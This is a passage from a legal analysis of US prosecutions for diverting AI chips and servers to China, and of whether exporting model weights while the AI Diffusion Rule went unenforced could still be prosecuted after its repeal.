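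The staged warehouse is the strongest evidence of awareness in any of the four cases. It was set up for compliance staff and Commerce inspectors who were checking whether the servers had gone where export law allowed, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for doing that. A false label is weaker evidence because it might be meant to deceive a thief, a competitor or a tax collector.

Sun, a Super Micro contractor, pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, according to the court docket cited in the Reuters report *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026). Because he was a contractor, this was not a conviction of the company or of one of its employees. He admitted four counts, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026), one more than he had faced in March. The added count was conspiracy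 to obstruct justice.

Liaw denies the charges, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026), and is due in court on 3 May 2027. Chang remains at large. Sun's sentencing is set for 8 September 2027, and his plea agreement requires him to give information and testimony if prosecutors want it. EconoTimes dates that agreement to 12 November, five weeks after the plea date on the docket, so 12 November may be the date of a later filing.

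The most recent of the four cases concerns Greg Lui, who owns Earthmade Computer, a reseller near Los Angeles. Agents arrested him on 1 October 2026 on an indictment over servers worth more than $300 million, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). Prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 he told American manufacturers the servers were for permitted customers, sent them to Malaysia and Singapore, and had them re-exported to China. Earthmade allegedly received more than $176 million from two Malaysia-based shipping companies from January to October 2024. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* mentions controlled Nvidia components but no particular chip, and *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) notes that the Justice Department did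 not name the server maker.

IANS's *US man charged in $300 million China tech case* (2026) describes one transaction. In January 2024 Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or about $280,000 each, which went from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. Prosecutors say the packing list stated that the servers contained controlled chips that could not go to China without a licence. In March an alleged co-conspirator told a Malaysian official by email that the servers had gone on to a buyer in China.

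If Lui read the packing list, he learned the two facts that matter for wilfulness, that the chips were controlled and that exporting them to China required a licence. The email is weaker evidence against him because someone else wrote it, two months after the order. It helps to show where the servers went but is little evidence of what Lui knew when he bought them. An FBI official also said that Lui had sold technology to the Chinese government, but nobody has proved that there was a government buyer, and none of the three charges appears to require one.

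### Export charges and the charges beside them

Prosecutors combined ECRA with several older criminal laws, and the mix varies a good deal from one defendant to another.

| Defendant | ECRA | Smuggling | Money laundering | Other | Last reported position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho | Conspiracy, 4 violations | 3 counts | Conspiracy, 9 counts | None | Arrested November 2025 |
| Raymond | Conspiracy, 2 violations | 1 count | Conspiracy, 7 counts | None | Arrested November 2025 |
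| Li and Chen, each | Conspiracy, 1 violation | 1 count | Conspiracy | None | Arrested November 2025 |
| Hsu | Apparently none | 1 count | None | A five-year export offence | Pleaded guilty |
| Yuan | Conspiracy | None | None | None | Pleaded not guilty |
| Gong | None | Conspiracy | None | None | Pleaded not guilty |
| Liaw | Conspiracy | Conspiracy | None | Conspiracy to defraud the United States | Pleaded not guilty |
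| Chang | Conspiracy | Conspiracy | None | Conspiracy to defraud the United States | At large |
| Sun | Conspiracy | Conspiracy | None | Conspiracies to defraud the United States and obstruct justice | Pleaded guilty |
| Lui | Conspiracy | 1 count | Conspiracy | None | Arrested October 2026 |

Nine of the eleven defendants are charged with conspiring to violate ECRA or have admitted doing so. Only the four Janford defendants face ECRA counts for particular exports or attempts. The technical threshold matters less for a conspiracy charge because, under Lynch's ruling in Wu's case, such a charge can survive a mistake about the item's status.

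The other laws depend on the control list to different degrees. The smuggling statute makes it a crime to knowingly send goods out of the country in violation of any law. If that law is the licence requirement, prosecutors still have to prove that the goods needed a licence, but if it is the law against false export declarations, proving the lie may be enough. Conspiracy to defraud the United States covers agreements to obstruct a government function by deceit, so faking a warehouse inspection could support that charge regardless of the servers' exact performance. Money laundering includes bringing even legally obtained money into the country to promote certain crimes, so payments from Chinese buyers can lead to laundering charges.

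Hsu's guilty plea, the first conviction in an AI diversion case, probably did not cover the crime that an unlicensed export of model weights would have been. Many accounts treat his case as a landmark for export controls, and the press release says that he admitted "unlawful export activities" as well as smuggling. But Covering Katy News reports that the export count carried a maximum of five years, and an ECRA count would have carried 20. He most likely admitted giving false information in an export filing, which has a five-year maximum.

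The law firm Arnold & Porter (2025) also distinguishes Yuan's charge of conspiracy to violate ECRA from Gong's charge of conspiracy to smuggle goods. Gong allegedly directed the relabelling and Yuan allegedly organised inspections, so their closeness to the chips does not explain the difference. Prosecutors may have had better evidence of what Yuan understood about the export rules, but that is a guess.

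Prosecutors might not be able to use several of these alternatives against someone who sent model weights over the internet. The smuggling statute refers to merchandise, articles and objects, and a defendant could argue that a transmitted file is none of these. Exporters do not have to file a declaration for an electronic transmission, so there would usually be no false declaration to charge. The government would depend more heavily on ECRA, and therefore on the operation count.

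The values in the four cases also measure different things, so Dennis's total of about $974 million is not an estimate of how much hardware China obtained. It combines payments received in Tampa, chips exported or nearly exported in Texas, the servers that prosecutors say reached China in the Super Micro case, and the full value of Lui's alleged smuggling.

### Whether anyone disputed the chips' status

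None of the press releases or news reports mentions a defendant who argued that the chips fell outside 3A090 or that the servers fell outside the related entry for computers. EconoTimes refers to a ruling that excluded key evidence in one of five chip cases it surveyed, but identifies neither the case nor the evidence. Defendants who deny the charges could still dispute the classification at trial, so the absence of any reported challenge so far is only weak evidence that they accept the classification.

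The dispute in these cases is mostly about where the chips were going and who knew. Exports to Malaysia and Singapore did not need licences when Lui's alleged shipments left Los Angeles, so a server full of controlled chips could lawfully go to a real customer in either country. The same server needed a licence if the exporter knew it would continue to China. A smuggler therefore had to lie about the customer, which left contracts, leases, packing lists and repainted labels for investigators to find. Since November 2026, exports to Malaysia and Singapore have generally needed licences, so prosecutors may be able to prove a violation as soon as the goods leave the United States, without tracing them to China.

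Other cases follow the same route. In Los Angeles, prosecutors charged Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang under ECRA over chips worth tens of millions of dollars, according to the Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*. In a March 2026 case, the Department of Justice alleges that three people named Thai companies as the buyers of servers meant for China. Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people in August 2026, alleging that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's newer B300 chips had entered China.

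The chip cases offer some support for the view that performance thresholds work well in court. The H100 and H200 are at more than three times the TPP threshold for 3A090.a, and the B200 is at about 7.5 times, so a defendant who relabeled such chips would gain little by hiring an expert to argue about the formula.

The 400 A100s in the Janford case are a better test, because the A100's TPP is only 4 per cent above the threshold. Even that small margin leaves little to dispute, since every A100 of the same type has the same published figure. By contrast, if an expert estimates that a model's training compute was 4 per cent above 10^26 operations, and the estimate has a standard deviation of 10 per cent, as in the engineer's case, there is only about a 65 per cent chance that the model was over the threshold.

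No jury is known to have examined the A100's figures either. When a defendant pleads guilty, the judge checks that the facts support the plea, but nobody cross-examines an engineer about MacTOPS. Sun had strong reasons to plead guilty that were unrelated to the chips' performance. Cameras had filmed him with the hair dryer, and his agreement to cooperate may shorten his sentence. His plea therefore shows that the government can prove concealment, but it is much weaker evidence that a numerical threshold would survive a well-funded challenge.

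A case about the slower gaming cards would be a harder test of the chip rules. Their classification depends on how they were marketed, so a defendant's mistake about it might be reasonable.

### Cadence and the forbidden customer

In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, a California company that makes chip design tools, agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls and to pay more than $140 million in criminal and civil penalties. The customer in the case was China's National University of Defense Technology, which BIS had put on the Entity List in 2015 because of its work on supercomputers thought to support nuclear weapons research.

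The case depended on who the buyer was, not on the performance of Cadence's tools. Many other Chinese customers could lawfully buy such tools at the time, but this university was on the Entity List, so selling it anything subject to the EAR required a licence. Employees of Cadence's Chinese business sold to the university under the alias Central South CAD Center. One sales manager told colleagues to use that name in English and to write the university's real name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was too sensitive.

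A prosecutor in such a case has to prove that two names belonged to one customer and that people at the company knew it. Emails, delivery addresses and staff lists can show both. Concealing the customer's name is also good evidence of wilfulness, because that name triggered the licence requirement. Hiding a model's name would be weaker evidence under a compute-based control, because nobody can tell from the name how many operations the model's training took.

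Similar evidence could have supported a case about model weights if the recipient was on the Entity List. The government would still have had to show that the file was subject to the EAR, which is easy for closed weights copied from a laboratory in California, but it would not have had to count the operations used to train the model.

### Ding and the charge of stealing secrets

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files to a personal account while secretly working with two technology companies in China. The files described the chips, networks and software of the data centres where Google trains its models. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors did not charge him under ECRA.

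To prove that the files were trade secrets, the government had to show that Google took reasonable steps to protect them and that they were valuable because others did not have them. To prove economic espionage, it also had to show that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body controlled by one. Ding had pasted material into a notes application on his work laptop and converted it to PDF files before uploading it. Prosecutors argued that he did this to avoid detection.

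Closed model weights would fit these charges well. A laboratory keeps them secret, spends a great deal on security, and would lose much of their value if a competitor had a copy. This is true whether training took more or less than 10^26 operations. An employee who steals weights could face up to ten years for each theft count, or 15 for each espionage count, and prosecutors would not have to establish whether compute used for synthetic data or discarded checkpoints counts toward the total.

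Trade-secret law cannot entirely replace an export control, because it protects the owner of the weights. If a laboratory sold its own weights to a customer in a country under an arms embargo, there would be no theft. Only export law would apply, and under 4E091 the case would have depended on whether the model's training compute exceeded the threshold. The laboratory would have the training logs, so prosecutors could at least obtain the compute figure.

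No Justice Department announcement or press report on these cases mentions a charge over model weights, under 4E091 or otherwise. A search of every federal docket would be stronger evidence, but it would still miss sealed cases, and a complaint may cite only ECRA and leave the classification code to an affidavit.

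## Liability under a rule that stayed on the books unenforced

Nobody has faced charges over model weights, probably in part because the Commerce Department gave up on 4E091 before exporters had to comply with it. On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the department announced that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. The entry stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another eighteen months, so anyone who exported covered weights without a licence in that period violated a regulation that was still law.

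### The reasons for dropping the rule

The department's announcement called the policies behind the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive", as GAO records, and predicted severe harm to American industry. Critics outside government had argued that broad licensing would push foreign buyers towards other suppliers, helping those suppliers catch up. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* notes that the announcement came while President Trump was visiting the United Arab Emirates, where the two governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus that would reportedly need hundreds of thousands of advanced American chips.

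Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarise BIS's original aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to countries and companies that accepted security conditions. Dropping the rule removed the conditions along with the restrictions. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a research institute in Washington, argues in *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) that officials dropped the rule without making clear which older controls survived, and so opened a loophole for selling chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. FDD cites a surge in orders from Southeast Asia as evidence, but concedes that nobody knows how many of those chips went to Chinese firms. A boom in data-centre construction would have raised orders anyway.

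Both sides were arguing mainly about chips. Morrison Foerster noted soon after the announcement that BIS had not specifically addressed the controls on weights, and that these might return in another form. The instruction to staff covered the whole rule, so 4E091, the control on weights, also went unenforced.

### "Announced" or "initiated"

Commerce published two versions of the announcement. In the web version it "announced" a rescission, and in a PDF dated a day earlier it "initiated" one. The PDF's wording was more legally accurate, because an agency normally has to issue a new regulation to remove an old one. Commerce told GAO in January 2026 that it had only begun that process.

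The process was slow. The Federal Register (2025) record of the AI Diffusion Rule links to a 2025 regulatory agenda entry titled "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". In March 2026 Commerce withdrew a different draft rule, which would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) quotes an official's remark that discussions had been preliminary, but no reason for the withdrawal.

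### The GAO decision of 12 May 2026

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO in November 2025 whether the announcement was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. That 1996 statute requires agencies to send each rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before it takes effect, and it gives Congress a fast procedure for rejecting the rule.

GAO found that the rescission Commerce announced was not yet open to review, because Commerce had not taken the steps needed to carry it out. But the announcement's instruction not to enforce was already complete. GAO concluded that this instruction met the definition of a rule because it applied to every exporter, had future effect and changed how the agency would act, so Commerce should have sent it to Congress.

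Commerce replied that it had only told the public how it meant to use its enforcement discretion. GAO had accepted similar arguments before. In 2023 the Education Department said that for a year it would not report student borrowers' missed payments to credit bureaus or treat the borrowers as in default. Payments remained due and interest kept building up, so GAO found no change in anyone's obligations. But GAO ruled against a credit union regulator that had withdrawn a requirement to report income from overdraft fees, because the withdrawal changed what credit unions had to do. GAO treated the export announcement like the overdraft withdrawal, partly because Commerce had told it that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact" on the market.

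GAO's distinction is less clear than it suggests, because by its own account the licence requirement remained legally in effect, much as the obligation to make loan payments had. A better distinction may be that borrowers knew enforcement would resume after twelve months, while exporters had good reason to think it never would.

GAO's opinion binds neither courts nor prosecutors, but it did change the advice companies received. Pillsbury told clients that no legally valid action had exempted them from the rule and that exporters of covered weights in particular should keep checking transactions against it. BIS had not sent the announcement to Congress when the firm wrote. Warren had the opinion printed in the Congressional Record on 18 May, which the Senate treats as starting the time limit for a vote of disapproval. Congress would still have needed the president's signature, or enough votes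 to override a veto, to reject the non-enforcement policy.

### The guidance of 31 May 2026

Less than three weeks after the GAO decision, BIS explained what its promise not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule covered. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5, even for delivery elsewhere. For the more powerful chips, the rule moved this requirement into the same section as the new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the rule, some exporters wondered whether the older requirement still applied.

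According to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the non-enforcement policy applied only to requirements that the AI Diffusion Rule had added. Exporting advanced chips to a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore still required a license, while exporting them to a Singaporean bank did not. In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the same applied to servers and other products containing those chips.

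FDD took the guidance as a sign that American firms had been making illicit sales. BIS did not say that, but lawyers saw some risk for past sales. Crowell & Moring advised companies that might have broken the requirement to consider reporting themselves to BIS, which can reduce the penalty.

BIS did not mention model weights in the guidance, but its reasoning favours people who exported them, because weights as such had not required a licence before 4E091, so all of that control was new. The guidance also shows that relying on such promises can be risky, since chip exporters who had read the 2025 announcement broadly learned a year later that BIS read it narrowly.

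### The repeal and what it left in place

BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 (91 Fed. Reg. 74970). The repeal removed 4E091 and the worldwide licence requirement for chips. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept the Advanced Compute Manufacturing licence exception and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. BIS also restored the earlier licence requirements for chips going to three of the EAR's country groups, including D:5.

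An agency repealing a rule can add a savings clause to settle how the old rule applies to matters already under way. Morrison Foerster mention one, a conditional 30-day allowance for qualifying shipments already en route. It helps an exporter whose servers were at sea on 19 November, but not someone who sent a file in January. In its summary of the repeal, BIS mentions neither an amnesty for earlier violations nor a clause preserving liability for them, so that liability depends on the general law.

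### An export in January 2026

Suppose that on 20 January 2026 a laboratory in California sent a closed model's weights to a hosting company headquartered in the United Arab Emirates. Training had taken 3 × 10^26 operations, neither exclusion note applied, and the laboratory had no licence. The exception for companies from favoured countries did not apply, so the transfer violated the EAR in force at the time.

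Pillsbury gives the limitation period under ECRA as five years, so prosecutors could bring charges until about 20 January 2031. The next presidential term begins in January 2029, so officials who had no part in the non-enforcement policy would have two years to reconsider it. The deadline for conspiracy charges could be later, because the limitation period generally runs from the last act in furtherance of the conspiracy.

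The repeal would probably not stop prosecutions for earlier violations either. In *United States v. Hark* (1944), the government had charged several people with selling beef above the wartime maximum price. The trial court dismissed the case because the price regulation had been revoked before the indictment, but the Supreme Court reinstated it. Under an old common-law rule, repealing a criminal statute ended prosecutions for earlier violations. The court held that this rule did not extend to revoking a regulation, because the statute that created the offence was still in force.

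That reasoning applies well to ECRA. Its penalties section still makes it a crime to wilfully violate the EAR, and on 20 January 2026 the EAR included 4E091. The laboratory's lawyers could point out that price control was still national policy in 1944, whereas the government had abandoned the control on weights. I would not expect this argument to succeed, because the court in *Hark* looked to the statute's policy, and Congress has not abandoned export control.

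### Who decides whether to prosecute

BIS agents investigate criminal violations of ECRA, but Justice Department lawyers bring the charges, as they did in all the chip cases. GAO was therefore too broad about criminal cases when it wrote in its decision that Commerce has exclusive responsibility for both civil and criminal enforcement. The May 2025 instruction went to Commerce's enforcement staff, and no similar promise from the Justice Department has come to light.

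In practice, a prosecutor would want BIS's help, because someone has to testify that the laboratory had no licence and explain the control list entry to the jury, and BIS officials are the obvious witnesses. A case was therefore very unlikely while BIS stood by its policy of not enforcing the rule. A later administration could change the policy at both the Commerce and Justice Departments.

The Ninth Circuit considered an earlier pause in enforcement in *United States v. McIntosh* (2016). Congress had barred the Justice Department from spending money to interfere with state medical marijuana laws, and the court let defendants who had complied with those laws ask for a halt to their prosecutions. But it warned that marijuana remained illegal under federal law, and that if Congress restored the money, the government could prosecute people for what they had done in the meantime. A press release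 from Commerce presumably did not make violating the export rule lawful, since even a spending ban enacted by Congress did not legalize marijuana.

### Relying on what officials said

The laboratory's best legal defence would be that the government had misled it. The leading case is *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), about a company that discharged industrial waste into the Monongahela River without a permit. The company said that the Army Corps of Engineers had long interpreted the relevant 1899 law as covering only waste that obstructed navigation. The Supreme Court held that the law did cover the company's waste, but that the company must have a chance to show that the Corps had misled it, because it is unjust to convict someone whom the government has deprived of fair warning. The company would have to show that it had actually relied on the Corps and that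 doing so was reasonable.

That case would help the laboratory in two ways. The Corps was wrong about the law, so an official statement can support the defence even if it has no legal force. GAO's finding that Commerce should have gone to Congress first would therefore not defeat the defence. The Corps was also not the body that prosecuted the company, so the government could not simply answer that BIS and the Justice Department are separate.

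The difficulty is that the Corps had described what the law prohibited, while BIS described what its staff would do. BIS's promise not to enforce the rule did not mean that the rule no longer applied.

Even so, the announcement went further than a promise about staff. Its title used the word "rescission", and its text put the rule's requirements in the past tense. Morrison Foerster, whose lawyers specialise in this field, used the heading "Now-Rescinded AI Diffusion Rule" in a 2025 alert. If specialists could describe the rule that way, a judge might well find that a laboratory reasonably believed it had been rescinded. The defence looks fairly strong for exports in January 2026 and weaker for exports after the GAO decision, in which GAO said plainly that the rule was still in effect.

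### Why wilfulness would be hard to prove

A prosecutor would also have to show that the laboratory knew the export was unlawful. Managers who read the announcement and honestly believed that the control was gone did not act wilfully, even if a more careful reader would have noticed the word "initiated". The belief need not be reasonable, although jurors are less likely to believe that anyone held it if it makes no sense.

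Good legal advice could leave a company worse off. Suppose the laboratory's lawyers had written a memo saying that 4E091 was still law but that BIS would not enforce it. Managers who read the memo and sent the weights anyway would have known that they needed a licence. Attorney-client privilege would normally keep the memo from the jury, but the laboratory would probably lose that protection if it cited the advice in its defence.

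The government's later statements would help the defence too. In the repeal, BIS wrote that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced" and that it was formalising a rescission announced in May 2025. BIS wrote this ten months after the export, so it cannot show what the managers believed at the time, but it would make it awkward for a prosecutor to argue that nobody could honestly have thought the rule was no longer in effect.

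An employee who sent the weights secretly, under a false file name, would have more trouble claiming to have relied on a press release. But the secrecy might show only that the employee feared the employer. Prosecutors could also charge theft of trade secrets without relying on 4E091.

The date of the export affects all these arguments:

| Date of export | Was a licence required under 4E091? | Main obstacles to a conviction |
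|---|---|---|
| 13 January to 14 May 2025 | Probably not, as compliance was not yet due | No violation |
| 15 May 2025 to 11 May 2026 | Yes | Wilfulness and reliance |
| 12 May to 18 November 2026 | Yes | The same, but weaker after the GAO decision |
| From 19 November 2026 | No | No violation |

### Civil penalties and later dealings

BIS could seek a civil penalty from the laboratory without proving wilfulness. But it would have to explain why it was penalising conduct that its own announcement had invited, and the laboratory could argue that it lacked fair notice. A future head of BIS might still try, and the threat of losing export privileges could push the laboratory to settle.

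The violation could also affect people who handle the weights later. General Prohibition 10 forbids using, storing, servicing or otherwise dealing with an item while knowing that someone exported it in violation of the EAR. Pillsbury mentions this as a complication of the non-enforcement period. If an American engineer helps the Emirati host maintain the model in 2027, knowing how it got there, they might commit a new violation with its own five-year limitation period, even though sending the same weights that day would need no licence under 4E091.

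BIS seems to have had this problem in mind for chips. In the May 2026 guidance it told bona fide data-centre operators that, until further notice, they need not stop the "use, storage, disposal, or servicing" of their equipment, but it gave no such assurance about weights. General Prohibition 10 covers all four activities.

### The dispute over earlier data centres

Assertions in the repeal, which Morrison Foerster considers contestable, also reopened the question of whether data centres abroad are liable for having rented chips to Chinese companies. BIS presents the new control on remote access, § 744.24, as a logical extension of the existing controls on supplying chips to the same companies. Wiley's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, instead treats it as a material narrowing of BIS's earlier position on cloud computing.

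BIS did not consider renting out computing power an export, but the original sale of the chips needed a licence if they were "for" a company headquartered in China. Suppose a Malaysian operator bought 5,000 H100s and rented all of them to one Chinese developer under a contract signed before the purchase. BIS could argue that the chips were for the developer from the start. The operator could reply that it owned and ran the chips, and that the developer received only a service.

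The operator would have a better reliance defence than the laboratory that exported weights. In its opinions of 2009 and 2014, BIS stated what the law covered, as the Corps had in its interpretation, rather than merely promising not to enforce it. However, BIS wrote those opinions for ordinary cloud computing, and a court might doubt that they extended to a data centre built around a single Chinese customer.

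BIS has threatened export restrictions on operators who carry on without a licence. These would do more to cut off the operators' supply of chips than to punish them for past conduct. FDD had asked for more in June, urging Commerce to begin revoking Chinese firms' access to unlawfully obtained chips and Congress to investigate how many such chips there were.
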